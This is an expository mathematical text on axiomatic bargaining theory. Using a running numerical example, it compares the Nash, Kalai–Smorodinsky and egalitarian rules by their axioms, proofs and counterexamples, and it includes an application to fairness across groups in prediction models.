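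After the rescaling, x + y is at most 2 throughout S, whatever the shape of S. Suppose S contained a point (1 + a, 1 + b) with a + b positive. By convexity S would also contain (1 + εa, 1 + εb) for every ε between 0 and 1. The product there is 1 + ε(a + b) + ε²ab, which exceeds 1 if ε is small enough, but 1 is the largest product in S. When S includes points that leave a player worse off than at d, a triangle may not cover all of it, so Nash drew a large square with one side on the line x + y = 2.

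The proof of Kalai's theorem starts from a small square inside S and enlarges it, while the proof of Nash's theorem starts from a large triangle around S and cuts it down. The triangle touches S at the Nash outcome, so only the slope of the boundary there matters, and how much either person could get elsewhere has no effect.

Each axiom rules out some alternatives to the Nash rule. Without symmetry, the remaining axioms also allow the weighted Nash rules, which raise each person's gain to a power before multiplying. With powers of 3/4 for person 1 and 1/4 for person 2, the outcome in the running example is (9, 2). Without scale invariance, they also allow the egalitarian rule, since the feasible point with the largest equal gains keeps that position when other points are removed.

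On comprehensive sets, we can replace weak Pareto optimality with the requirement that everyone get strictly more than at the disagreement point. Suppose F picked (3, 2) from the set S in the running example. If we halve both people's utilities, scale invariance makes F pick (1.5, 1) from the halved set. But the halved set lies inside S and contains (3, 2), because S contains (6, 4), so contraction independence makes F pick (3, 2) from it instead. The same contradiction arises whenever another point in S gives everyone more than F's choice does, if we divide each person's utilities by the factor by which theirs would rise.

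Most of the controversy concerns contraction independence. Nash defended it by supposing that two rational people would accept a certain point as fair if T were the feasible set. They should then be willing to promise each other not to seek any bargain outside a smaller set that contains this point, since that promise binds them less than agreeing on the point itself. The promise makes the smaller set their feasible set, so the same point should be fair there.

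Nakamura (2025), in *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives and generalized Nash bargaining solutions*, gives the usual objection to independence of irrelevant alternatives: when the feasible set shrinks, the balance of bargaining power can shift too. Somebody who could have had 12 seems to have more to bargain with than somebody whose best option is 6. Nash's two people lose no bargaining power, because they give up the other options voluntarily after finding the fair point. People who never had those options are in a different position. The objection has less force against an arbitrator who ranks outcomes by a welfare function fixed in advance, since removing some outcomes does not change the ranking of the rest. Nakamura notes that for such an arbitrator, scale invariance becomes the questionable axiom.

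### The Kalai–Smorodinsky theorem

The Nash rule can make a person worse off even when new agreements improve that person's options. Let T be the set with corners (0, 0), (12, 0), (7.5, 3) and (0, 6). The Nash rule picks (7.5, 3). Suppose the group then discovers an agreement worth (6, 4). Adding it, and the lotteries it makes possible, turns T into the running example S. For any utility strictly between 3 and 6 that person 2 demands, person 1 can now get more than before. Yet the Nash outcome moves to (6, 4), so person 1 loses 1.5. The outcome moves because person 2 gains a third while person 1 loses only a fifth, which raises the product of gains from 22.5 to 24.

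Individual monotonicity excludes this. In the form that Kıbrıs gives, it requires that if the feasible set grows and the ideal payoffs of everyone except person i stay the same, person i does not lose. In the example, person 2's ideal payoff is 6 both before and after, so person 1 must not end up with less. For two people, Kalai and Smorodinsky proved that their rule is the only one that is individually monotonic as well as Pareto optimal, symmetric and scale-invariant. (Howard Raiffa had proposed the rule in 1953.)

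To see that the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is individually monotonic, suppose the feasible set grows, person 2's ideal payoff stays the same, and person 1 gets less. Person 1's ideal payoff cannot have fallen, so person 1 now gets a smaller fraction of it. The rule gives both people the same fraction of their ideal payoffs, so person 2 gets less as well. Both would then prefer the old outcome, which is still feasible. This is a contradiction, because the rule never picks a point that both could improve on.

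The uniqueness proof again uses a rescaling and one symmetric set. Let F be a rule that satisfies the axioms. In the running example, divide person 1's utilities by 12 and person 2's by 6, so that the ideal point becomes (1, 1) and the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome becomes (4/7, 4/7). The kite with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (4/7, 4/7) and (0, 1) lies inside the rescaled S and has the same ideal point. The kite is symmetric, so F picks (4/7, 4/7) from it. Individual monotonicity, applied to each person in turn, then gives both people at least 4/7 in the rescaled S. No other feasible point does that, so F picks (4/7, 4/7), which is (48/7, 24/7) in the original units.

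Because the proof compares only sets with the same ideal point, a weaker axiom is enough, as Alvin Roth observed in 1979. This axiom requires that nobody loses when the set grows and the ideal point stays the same. Among problems whose ideal point is (1, 1), the axiom is the strong monotonicity of Kalai's theorem, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is the egalitarian rule. The inner set is a kite instead of a square only because it has to include (1, 0) and (0, 1) to keep the ideal point at (1, 1).

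The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule violates contraction independence. Suppose we remove from S every agreement that gives person 1 more than 48/7 (about 6.86). The old outcome (6.86, 3.43) is still available, but person 1's ideal payoff drops from 12 to 6.86. The outcome therefore moves to about (4.97, 4.34), and person 1 loses almost 2 units because we removed agreements that the group was not going to choose. A defender of the rule would reply that accepting 6.86 is a large concession when person 1's ideal payoff is 12, but no concession when nothing better than 6.86 exists.

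### Which axioms each rule satisfies

The Nash rule violates strong monotonicity. On the set with corners (0, 0), (9, 0), (4.5, 4.5) and (0, 6), it picks (4.5, 4.5), beyond which person 2 loses a full unit for each unit person 1 gains. When the set grows to S, that loss falls to a third of a unit, the Nash outcome moves to (6, 4), and person 2's payoff drops from 4.5 to 4. Individual monotonicity does not rule out this drop, because person 1's ideal payoff has risen from 9 to 12.

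For the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the starting set has corners (0, 0), (6, 0), (6, 4) and (0, 6). Each person's ideal payoff is 6, so the rule picks (4.5, 4.5). Expanding this set to S adds only agreements that give person 1 more than 6 and person 2 less than 4. Person 1's ideal payoff doubles, and person 2's payoff falls from 4.5 to 24/7, a loss of almost a quarter. The Nash rule picks (6, 4) from both this set and S. The egalitarian rule picks (4.5, 4.5) from S and from both smaller sets.

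| Axiom | Egalitarian | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak Pareto optimality | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Pareto optimality | only on strictly comprehensive sets | yes | yes for two people | yes |
| Symmetry | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Translation invariance | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Scale invariance | no | yes | yes | no |
| Contraction independence | yes | yes | no | yes |
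| Individual monotonicity | yes | no | yes | no |
| Strong monotonicity | yes | no | no | no |

The entries apply to convex, comprehensive sets. Those for the utilitarian rule also assume that only one point has the largest sum of utilities. The Nash rule satisfies contraction independence, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule satisfies individual monotonicity, and the egalitarian rule satisfies both.

### Why no rule gets both

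No rule satisfies weak Pareto optimality, symmetry, scale invariance and strong monotonicity together. This follows from the argument about monotone paths, but the running example also proves it directly.

Suppose F satisfies all four axioms. Then F must pick the midpoint (A/2, B/2) of the slanted edge of any triangle with corners (0, 0), (A, 0) and (0, B). Dividing person 1's utilities by A and person 2's by B makes the triangle symmetric, so F picks (1/2, 1/2), and scale invariance converts this back to (A/2, B/2). We now compare S with three triangles.

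| Triangle | Relation to S | Outcome | What strong monotonicity implies for S |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), (12, 0), (0, 6) | inside S | (6, 3) | person 1 gets at least 6 and person 2 at least 3 |
| (0, 0), (18, 0), (0, 6) | contains S | (9, 3) | person 2 gets at most 3 |
| (0, 0), (12, 0), (0, 8) | contains S | (6, 4) | person 1 gets at most 6 |

F must therefore pick (6, 3) from S. But (6.5, 3.5) is feasible and better for both people, which contradicts weak Pareto optimality.

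Each rule avoids the contradiction at a different step. The Nash rule gives person 2 a payoff of 4 in S but only 3 in the larger triangle with corner (18, 0). The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule exceeds both upper limits, giving person 1 about 6.86 and person 2 about 3.43 in S. The egalitarian rule selects (4, 4) from the inner triangle instead of the midpoint, because under this rule the fact that person 1's scale runs to 12 and person 2's to 6 is information about the two people. Which step to reject therefore depends on whether utilities can be compared between people, and an analyst who thinks they cannot has to accept that new options will sometimes hurt somebody.

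### The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule as a maximin rule

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is itself a maximin rule, but for rescaled gains. It maximises the smallest value of

(xᵢ − dᵢ) / (aᵢ − dᵢ),

where aᵢ is person i's ideal payoff.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule agrees with the egalitarian rule when the ideal gains are equal. In a variant of the tariff example from Kıbrıs, the Union's utility from a tariff t is still 1 − t, but the candidate country is risk-averse, with utility √t. Both ideal payoffs are 1, so these two rules set the tariff at 0.38, where each side gets 0.62. The Nash rule sets it at 1/3, which gives the Union 0.67 and the candidate 0.58.

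Rachmilevitch (2011), in *Fairness in Bargaining and the Kalai-Smorodinsky Solution*, derives the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule from a different pair of fairness ideas. The egalitarian rule equalises gains, while the equal-loss rule equalises losses from the ideal point. In the running example, the equal-loss rule picks (8.4, 2.4), where each person falls 3.6 short. Rachmilevitch proposes that a rule should give each person at least the smaller of the payoffs that these two rules assign. For two people, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is the only scale-invariant rule that does so, because both rules choose the same point once the ideal point is rescaled to (1, 1), and each person must get at least their payoff there. With more than two people, no scale-invariant rule meets the requirement.

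Roth also proved in 1979 that no rule satisfies all of Kalai and Smorodinsky's axioms for three or more people. Suppose A contains every lottery between (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), along with everything below these points. Any Pareto optimal outcome in A gives person 3 exactly 1. Adding (1, 1, 0) and the lotteries that come with it makes the set symmetric, so a symmetric and Pareto optimal rule must pick (2/3, 2/3, 2/3). Person 3's payoff falls from 1 to 2/3, although everyone's ideal payoff is 1 in both sets.

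The plain Kalai–Smorodinsky rule avoids the conflict by giving up efficiency. It picks (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) from A, where person 3 could have 1 without anyone else getting less. Imai (1983), in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, restores efficiency by applying leximin to the fractions, which gives (1/2, 1/2, 1). This requires a weaker monotonicity axiom, which protects a person only when the combinations of payoffs available to the others stay the same. Adding (1, 1, 0) lets persons 1 and 2 both have 1, so the axiom no longer protects person 3. Imai's theorem also needs a weak form of contraction independence that applies only when the ideal point does not change.

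### Rules between the three

If the egalitarian rule ignores ideal payoffs and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule divides gains in proportion to them, there should be rules in between. With the disagreement point at the origin, choose a number p that is at least 0 and pick the largest feasible multiple of

(a₁ᵖ, …, aₙᵖ).

The number p measures how much a large ideal payoff helps a person. The rule is the egalitarian rule when p = 0 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule when p = 1. In the running example, p = 1/2 gives about (5.77, 4.08), and p = 2 gives about (8.73, 2.18), which favours person 1 more than the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule does.

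Economists have characterised this family for three or more people. Given translation invariance, the theorem requires that the outcome does not depend on people's names, that everyone gains something, that multiplying all utilities by one number multiplies the outcome by it, and that the rule is individually monotonic. It also uses weakened versions of two axioms that would be too strong in full. Contraction independence applies only if the smaller set's ideal point is proportional to the larger one's. Multiplying two people's utilities by the same number must not change the ratio between their payoffs, whatever happens to the other people.

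These axioms make the ratio between two people's payoffs a function Ψ of the ratio between their ideal payoffs. Suppose three people have ideal payoffs of 1, 2 and 6. The third person gets Ψ(6) times as much as the first, and Ψ(3) times as much as the second, who gets Ψ(2) times as much as the first. Hence Ψ(6) = Ψ(3) · Ψ(2), and the same holds for any other ratios of ideal payoffs. Individual monotonicity prevents Ψ from decreasing, so Ψ must be a power function, Ψ(t) = tᵖ. With two people there is no such chain of comparisons, and many other functions qualify.

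The list includes neither full scale invariance nor any Pareto axiom. Requiring full scale invariance leaves only p = 1, and requiring full contraction independence leaves only p = 0. For example, the rule with p = 1/2 violates contraction independence. In the rectangle with sides 2 and 1, it picks (1.41, 1). If we remove every point that gives person 1 more than 1.41, (1.41, 1) is still feasible, but the rule now picks (1.19, 1).

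The Nash rule is not in the family, because different problems would need different values of p to reproduce its outcomes. In the running example, p would have to be about 0.585 to give the Nash outcome (6, 4). The Nash rule does satisfy midpoint domination, an axiom that requires a rule to give everyone at least their expected payoff from a lottery that makes one person, chosen at random, the dictator. For two people, that is half of each ideal payoff, or (6, 3) in the running example. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is the only member of the family that satisfies this axiom. The egalitarian rule violates it in the running example by giving person 1 only 4.5.

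Midpoint domination and contraction independence together characterise the Nash rule. The triangle with corners (0, 0), (12, 0) and (0, 8) contains S, and midpoint domination forces the outcome (6, 4) in that triangle. Contraction independence then makes (6, 4) the outcome for S as well. So any two of three properties (membership of the family, midpoint domination and contraction independence) select one of the three rules, and no rule has all three. This characterisation of the Nash rule does not assume symmetry or scale invariance, although the rule satisfies both.

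Nakamura connects the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules by weakening contraction independence. The weak version applies only when all players have equal maximum utilities, both before and after the contraction. It therefore lets the outcome change when a contraction removes only one player's best options. Nakamura allows feasible sets that are not convex and rules that return several outcomes. On that domain, the weak axiom, scale invariance, anonymity, continuity and a mild Pareto condition characterise a class of rules.

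In the simplest rules of this class, an arbitrator converts each payoff into a fraction of that person's maximum and fixes a set of possible weights for the people. An outcome's score is the lowest weighted product of the fractions that any of these weights gives, and the arbitrator picks the outcome with the highest score. If only equal weights are possible, this is the Nash rule. If all weights are possible, the lowest product puts all the weight on the person with the smallest fraction, which gives the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. If each person's weight can be anything from 0.45 to 0.55, the outcome in the running example is (6.6, 3.6), between the Nash outcome (6, 4) and the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome (6.86, 3.43).

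### An application to fair prediction

Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, apply the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule to machine learning, where one prediction model often has to serve several groups of people. The groups are the bargainers, and each group's utility is the negative of the model's average error for that group. The disagreement point comes from the error of a crude baseline, such as always predicting the average, and the ideal point comes from the best model for each group alone. They propose maximising the smallest fraction of possible improvement that any group receives.

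One of their examples predicts the incomes of workers in North Dakota from age, using the 2018 American Community Survey. Age improves predictions about ten times as much for non-white workers as for white workers. Minimax regret, a common criterion that corresponds to the equal-loss rule, gives the non-white group 82% of its possible improvement but leaves the white group worse off than the baseline, by 74% of what that group could have gained. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each group 57% of its possible improvement. Across 400 combinations of state, grouping and predictive feature, the two groups' possible improvements were within about 25% of each other in only 27% of cases.

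Nash needed scale invariance because the unit of each person's utility is arbitrary. Here the errors of the two groups of workers are in the same unit, so equalising the fraction of its possible gain that each group receives rests on a judgement about fairness, that a group whose incomes are hard to predict should not have to give up its small gain for the other group's large one. This judgement is defensible, but it needs its own argument. Han and colleagues accept that someone who cares more about strong monotonicity should use the egalitarian rule, but their table of axioms wrongly marks that rule as violating contraction independence.

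They also write that individual monotonicity makes richer classes of models benefit every group, but this is true only if the richer class leaves the other groups' best possible results unchanged. If a new feature greatly improves the best model for one group and does little for the other, the second group's predictions can get worse, just as person 2 fell from 4.5 to 24/7 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.

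## Can the rule be characterised without a monotonicity axiom?

Strong monotonicity restricts how people's payoffs change when the feasible set grows. Another approach uses axioms that only specify when the outcome must stay the same. Xu and Yoshihara (2004), in *A New Insight into Three Bargaining Solutions in Convex Problems*, characterise the egalitarian rule in this way. They combine Nash's contraction independence with a counterpart for growing sets, expansion independence:

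If the feasible set grows from A to B, and F(A) is still Pareto optimal in B, then F(B) = F(A).

The argument for this axiom is that every move away from a Pareto optimal point hurts at least one person, so the new options do not justify leaving the old agreement. The egalitarian rule satisfies the axiom because an equal-gains point that remains on the boundary of the larger set is still the last feasible point on the 45-degree line.

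The other three rules violate it. In the previous section's expansions, the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome moved from (4.5, 4.5) to (6.86, 3.43) and the Nash outcome from (7.5, 3) to (6, 4), although both old points remain Pareto optimal in the running example S. The utilitarian outcome moves from (6, 4) to (12, 0) when agreements that give person 1 more than 6 become available.

### The theorem and its proof

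The egalitarian rule is the only rule that satisfies weak Pareto optimality, symmetry, contraction independence and expansion independence on convex, comprehensive problems with the disagreement point at the origin.

Let F satisfy the four axioms, and suppose it picks a point x with unequal coordinates from some set A. The proof shrinks A to a small set around x and then expands that set until it is symmetric.

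Let A be the running example and x the Nash outcome (6, 4). The box with corners (0, 0), (6, 0), (6, 4) and (0, 4) lies inside A and contains x, so F picks (6, 4) from the box by contraction independence. Let C consist of the box, its mirror image, in which the two people have swapped places, and all lotteries between the two. C has corners (0, 0), (6, 0), (6, 4), (4, 6) and (0, 6). The coordinates of each point in C add up to at most 10, so no point in C improves on (6, 4) for one person without hurting the other. By expansion independence, F picks (6, 4) from C. But C is symmetric, so F must give both people the same amount, which is a contradiction.

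The same steps work for any number of people. The box then contains everything below x, and C contains all rearrangements of the box and the lotteries between them. Rearranging coordinates does not change their sum, so x is Pareto optimal in C. Hence F can pick only points with equal coordinates, and the egalitarian point is the only one of these that is weakly Pareto optimal.

The published proof has a small gap. If x gives somebody zero, as (12, 0) does, the box under x is a line segment, but the axioms apply only to sets in which everyone can gain. We can fix this by adding a small point with equal coordinates, such as (1, 1), to the smaller set. The smaller set then has corners (0, 0), (12, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), and F still picks (12, 0) from it. Adding the mirror image produces the triangle with corners (0, 0), (12, 0) and (0, 12), where (12, 0) is Pareto optimal and the contradiction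 follows as before.

### A shorter list

Contraction independence is unnecessary given a stronger axiom from Thomson and Myerson's 1980 paper, independence of undominated alternatives. It requires the group to still choose F(A) from a larger set B whenever F(A) is weakly Pareto optimal in B. Xu and Yoshihara remark that this axiom, weak Pareto optimality and symmetry together characterise the egalitarian rule.

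To prove this, let t be the largest number for which (t, …, t) is in A. The cube of side t lies inside A, and F picks its corner (t, …, t) by symmetry and weak Pareto optimality. That corner is weakly Pareto optimal in A, so F picks it from A too.

With expansion independence, this proof works only if the egalitarian point is fully Pareto optimal in A. It always is on strictly comprehensive sets, so contraction independence is redundant there. On other sets, the shorter proof relies on a more questionable axiom, independence of undominated alternatives. If the unit square grows into a rectangle with sides 2 and 1, this axiom requires the group to stay at (1, 1). But person 1 could have 2 without person 2 getting less, so the argument that any move would hurt somebody does not apply.

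Expansion independence alone does not determine the outcome in the rectangle. For example, a rule could pick the midpoint between the egalitarian and leximin outcomes, which is (1.5, 1) in the rectangle. This rule is symmetric, weakly Pareto optimal and expansion independent. It satisfies expansion independence because its outcome is Pareto optimal only if the egalitarian and leximin outcomes coincide, and then they still coincide in any larger set in which that point remains Pareto optimal. But it violates contraction independence, because if we cut the rectangle down to sides 1.5 and 1, the rule moves to (1.25, 1) even though (1.5, 1) is still available. Xu and Yoshihara use a slightly more complicated mixture of the same two rules to show that contraction independence is not redundant.

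The other axioms are also necessary. Without expansion independence, the Nash and leximin rules both satisfy the remaining axioms. Without symmetry, the proportional rules do too, and without weak Pareto optimality, so does the rule that always selects the disagreement point.

### Is this list weaker than Kalai's?

Xu and Yoshihara present their theorem as a strengthening of Kalai's. They write that strong monotonicity and weak Pareto optimality imply contraction and expansion independence, but that the converse fails. In fact, the two independence axioms together imply strong monotonicity.

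Suppose F picks x from A, and x is Pareto optimal in another set C. By contraction independence, F picks x from the intersection of A and C. By expansion independence, it then picks x from C. So if F picks a point from one set, it picks that point from every set in which the point is Pareto optimal.

Suppose F picks x from one set and y from another, where x is better for one person and y is better for someone else. With two people, the line through x and y slopes downwards, and both points are Pareto optimal in the triangle below it. F would have to pick both from that triangle, which is impossible. With more people, a plane replaces the line. So of any two points that F picks, one gives everyone at least as much as the other. *Efficient Solutions to Bargaining Problems with Uncertain Disagreement Points* (Bossert and Peters, 1999) defines a monotone path by this property.

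Finally, let A be a subset of B, and suppose somebody gets less in B than in A. The ordering then implies that nobody gets more in B, so A contains F(B) because A is comprehensive. By contraction independence, F(A) = F(B), which contradicts the supposition. Hence nobody gets less in B than in A.

Conversely, strong monotonicity implies expansion independence, since any move from a Pareto optimal point would make someone worse off. If all the sets are strictly comprehensive, strong monotonicity and weak Pareto optimality together also imply contraction independence, so the two lists of axioms are equivalent for such sets.

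On sets with flat boundaries, strong monotonicity and weak Pareto optimality do not guarantee contraction independence. For example, a rule can follow a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), then horizontally to (2, 1), and then upwards at 45 degrees. It picks the last feasible point on this path, except when (1, 1) is feasible and person 2 cannot get more than 1. In that case, it picks the midpoint of the feasible part of the horizontal stretch. Nobody loses from new options under this rule. But it picks (1.5, 1) from the rectangle with sides 2 and 1, and (1.25, 1) from the rectangle with sides 1.5 and 1, although (1.5, 1) is feasible in both.

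*The Behavior of Solutions to Bargaining Problems on the Basis of Solidarity* (Xu and Yoshihara, 2006) uses a slightly weaker form of contraction independence, which applies only if the chosen point is Pareto optimal in the smaller set. Its theorem still holds, because x is Pareto optimal in the box below it. This weaker pair of axioms no longer implies strong monotonicity. A rule on the same path could pick the end of the horizontal stretch in the rectangle with sides 1.5 and 1, and return to (1, 1) whenever the flat top of the feasible set extends beyond 2. Such departures are possible only on flat boundaries.

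The 2004 theorem shows that anyone who accepts symmetry and weak Pareto optimality but rejects the egalitarian rule must reject a specific requirement that the outcome stay unchanged. It does not show that equality follows from weaker assumptions than Kalai's.

### The Kalai–Smorodinsky counterpart

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule satisfies both independence axioms if we restrict them to pairs of sets with the same ideal point. Xu and Yoshihara prove that it is the only weakly Pareto optimal, symmetric and scale-invariant rule that does so.

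The proof follows the same pattern as before, but the smaller set must have the same ideal point. Suppose F picks (6, 4) from the running example. Dividing person 1's utilities by 12 and person 2's by 6 turns this point into (1/2, 2/3) and the ideal point into (1, 1). We shrink the set to the kite with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (1/2, 2/3) and (0, 1), then add the mirror image (2/3, 1/2) and the lotteries it makes possible. The ideal point stays at (1, 1) throughout, so F has to pick (1/2, 2/3) from a symmetric set, which is impossible.

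With two people, the restricted contraction axiom is redundant. The Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome is then always Pareto optimal, so we can start from the symmetric kite below that outcome and expand it. With three or more people, the outcome can lie on a flat part of the boundary, and we need both axioms for the proof.

The restriction on contractions addresses the worry that losing options can shift bargaining power. Thomson notes in *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining* that Nash himself expressed misgivings about contraction independence in 1953, and that Luce and Raiffa criticised it in 1957. Requiring the ideal point to stay the same excludes some lopsided contractions.

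This restricted axiom barely distinguishes the competing rules, because the Nash rule satisfies it too. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) uses a set-valued version of it to characterise relative utilitarianism, which sets everyone's ideal payoff to 1 and then maximises the sum of utilities. The restricted expansion axiom does distinguish them. When the set with corner (7.5, 3) grows into the running example, the ideal point stays at (12, 6) and (7.5, 3) remains Pareto optimal, but the Nash and relative utilitarian rules both move to (6, 4).

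Full contraction independence would be too strong for the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. *Cooperative bargaining* (2013) shows that the only rule satisfying it together with symmetry, scale invariance and monotonicity for sets with the same ideal point is the one that leaves everyone at the disagreement point.

### Another route, through adding problems

Samet (1985), in *An Axiomatization of the Egalitarian Solutions*, also does without a monotonicity axiom, in a model where smaller coalitions can reach their own agreements. He starts from the axioms Sergiu Hart used for the Harsanyi solution, which rescales utilities so that one outcome both equalises gains and maximises their sum. Samet drops scale invariance and allows feasible sets with corners, and the remaining axioms characterise the symmetric egalitarian solution.

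One axiom, conditional additivity, requires that if a group faces two problems whose outcomes add up to a point on the boundary of the combined problem, that point is an outcome of the combined problem. Another axiom requires a group to divide a fixed total of utility equally when its members can transfer utility one for one and need everyone's agreement to obtain the total.

For two people and no smaller coalitions, the core of the proof resembles Xu and Yoshihara's. Let x be an outcome of some problem. By contraction independence, x is also an outcome of the problem that contains only x and everything below it. Combine that problem with a second one in which the two people can transfer utility but have a total of zero to share, so that its outcome is (0, 0). The combined problem contains all points whose coordinates add up to at most x₁ + x₂. By conditional additivity, x is an outcome of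 this problem too. The two people must divide its total equally, so x₁ = x₂.

Samet also shows that scale invariance would contradict the other axioms once sets can have corners. With two people, contraction independence gives the outcome (1, 1) for the set of points below (1, 1), because (1, 1) is the equal division of a total of 2. The set x/2 + 3y/2 ≤ 2 is a rescaled version of that equal-division problem, so its outcome is (2, 2/3). The sum of the two sets is x/2 + 3y/2 ≤ 4, and conditional additivity gives it the outcome (3, 5/3). But this sum is also twice the second set, so by scale invariance its outcome should be (4, 4/3).

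Samet suggests interpreting this as a limit on how far we can compare utilities using the problem alone. Where the boundary is smooth, its slope gives an exchange rate between two people's utilities. At a corner there is no single slope, so the comparison has to come from outside the problem.

### Rational choice, solidarity or inertia?

Contraction independence suits an arbitrator with a fixed ranking of outcomes, but expansion independence does not, because a new option can rank above the old choice even if the old choice is still Pareto optimal. This happens under the Nash rule.

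The usual expansion condition in rational choice theory, β, is different. It requires that if a rule chooses two options from a small set, it must choose both or neither from a larger one. Xu and Yoshihara, in *Rationality and Solutions to Nonconvex Bargaining Problems*, show that weaker versions of β and of its contraction counterpart α, together with efficiency and strict individual rationality, ensure that some ranking can explain a bargaining rule's choices. But β places no restriction on a rule that always picks a single point. *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (2025) uses an axiom called independence of irrelevant expansions, which applies when every outcome chosen from the larger set was already available in the smaller one. For a rule with a single outcome, this axiom is the same as contraction independence.

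Solidarity is a better justification. Xu and Yoshihara's 2006 paper proposes an axiom requiring that, between any two problems, everyone gains, everyone loses or nobody's payoff changes. With symmetry and weak Pareto optimality, this also characterises the egalitarian rule. The proof starts from the cube, where symmetry and weak Pareto optimality put the outcome at the corner. Moving from the cube to A cannot make everyone better off, because the corner is weakly Pareto optimal in A. It cannot make everyone worse off either, because the corner is still feasible and the new outcome would then not be weakly Pareto optimal. So the outcome stays at the corner.

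Solidarity in this sense is demanding because the two problems need not be nested or otherwise related. It also prevents one person from gaining while the others neither gain nor lose. Xu and Yoshihara suggest that contraction independence has a solidarity element too, which would give the Nash rule some claim to solidarity. But the utilitarian rule also satisfies contraction independence when there are no ties, and it gives person 2 nothing in the running example.

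Xu and Yoshihara also describe expansion independence as a certain inertia of the choice process. People often stay with an existing arrangement, and *Decision Analysis in Competitive and Cooperative Environments* (2010) develops a theory of this status-quo bias that includes the status quo in the description of the choice problem. Two people with the same options can then choose differently if they start from different places. A bargaining rule does not take the group's earlier agreement as an input, so it must pick the same outcome whatever that agreement was.

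This makes expansion independence much more restrictive than ordinary inertia. Suppose one group starts with the box below (6, 4) and another with the box below (3, 5), and each takes everything its box offers. Both boxes then grow into the running example, where (6, 4) and (3, 5) are both Pareto optimal. Inertia would let each group keep its own agreement, but a rule can pick only one outcome for the larger set. So no rule can satisfy both expansion independence and full Pareto optimality on all convex, comprehensive sets. The egalitarian rule avoids the conflict by picking (4, 4) from the first box and (3, 3) from the second, neither of which is Pareto optimal in the larger set. In the first box, person 1 gives up 2 units that they could have had without making person 2 worse off.

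## What follows from changes in the disagreement point?

A group's fallback positions can change while its options stay the same. For example, a union may build up a strike fund, or a country in tariff talks may get an offer from another trading partner. In the running example with corners (0, 0), (12, 0), (6, 4) and (0, 6), suppose person 1's disagreement utility rises from 0 to 3. The egalitarian rule then follows the 45-degree line from (3, 0), so its outcome moves from (4.5, 4.5) to (6.6, 3.6). The table also shows the outcome if person 2's disagreement utility rises from 0 to 2 instead.

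| Rule | d = (0, 0) | d = (3, 0) | d = (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | (4.5, 4.5) | (6.6, 3.6) | (3, 5) |
| Nash | (6, 4) | (7.5, 3) | (6, 4) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (6.86, 3.43) | (7.91, 2.73) | (5.14, 4.29) |

Under all three rules, person 1 benefits from a better fallback. Person 2 benefits under the egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules, but the Nash outcome does not change.

### When a better fallback must help

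Thomson (1987), in *Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point*, studied the requirement that nobody lose when their own fallback improves. The egalitarian, Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules all satisfy it. Rachmilevitch (2010), in *Disagreement point axioms and the egalitarian bargaining solution*, uses a strict version, disagreement point monotonicity:

If d′ᵢ > dᵢ and everyone else's disagreement utility stays the same, then Fᵢ(S, d′) > Fᵢ(S, d).

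For two people and strictly comprehensive convex sets, the egalitarian rule is the only one that satisfies disagreement point monotonicity, Pareto optimality, symmetry, translation invariance and contraction independence. These are Nash's axioms, except that disagreement point monotonicity replaces the part of scale invariance that concerns units.

To see how the proof works, suppose that F satisfies the axioms but picks (6, 4) from the running example. If we add 2 to all of person 2's utilities, the outcome becomes (6, 6) and the disagreement point becomes (0, 2). The edges of the shifted set are y = 8 − x/3 and y = 10 − 2x/3. We can extend both in straight lines past the axes. F still leaves nobody below the disagreement point, so its choice from the extended set lies in the shifted set. By contraction independence, that choice is still (6, 6).

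Let T be the set of all points with y ≤ 8 − x/3 and x ≤ 8 − y/3. T is symmetric, lies inside the extended set and contains (6, 6), so F picks (6, 6) from T when the disagreement point is (0, 2). If person 1's fallback rises from 0 to 2, the problem becomes symmetric, and F picks (6, 6) again. Person 1 has a better fallback but no higher payoff, which contradicts disagreement point monotonicity. The same argument excludes every other outcome with unequal gains. Rachmilevitch does not mention the extension past the axes in the proof, but without it T would not fit inside the feasible set.

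The proof also uses individual rationality, which for two people follows from the other axioms. Suppose F gave person 1 less than d₁. By contraction independence, the outcome stays the same if we remove every agreement that gives person 1 less than F does. If we then lower d₁ to the amount F gives person 1, person 1 has to end up with less than that amount, but no such agreement is left.

The strict inequality is essential, because the Nash rule satisfies all the axioms if the inequality is weak. In the table, the Nash outcome stays at (6, 4) when person 2's fallback rises to 2. At that corner, person 1 would lose three units for each further unit person 2 gains, which is too much for the product of gains to increase.

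On a smooth boundary this cannot happen. The slope of the boundary at a point x determines a single line of disagreement points for which x is the Nash outcome, and changing only one person's fallback moves the disagreement point off that line. If all feasible sets had smooth boundaries, the Nash rule would satisfy the strict axiom too, and the theorem would fail. So the theorem depends on what a rule should do at corners, which is also where Samet found that an outside comparison of utilities is needed. Rachmilevitch defends strictness by pointing out that people can always transfer utility in strictly comprehensive problems. This shows that the group can respond to a better fallback, but not that it should do so whatever the exchange rate.

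### Larger groups and unequal weights

Rachmilevitch does not know whether the theorem holds for three or more people without further assumptions. He offers two ways to extend it. Both add individual rationality and replace symmetry with anonymity, which requires that people's names never matter.

The first way adds disagreement betweenness. If d and d′ lead to the same outcome x in S, then every point on the line between them must also lead to x. Suppose that F gives everyone the same utility in a symmetric set, although person n has a better fallback than some of the others. By anonymity, the outcome stays the same if the other people trade fallbacks among themselves. By betweenness, it also stays the same if each of them has the average of their fallbacks. If we then lower person n's fallback to that average, the problem becomes symmetric and person n still gets the same utility, which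 contradicts disagreement point monotonicity.

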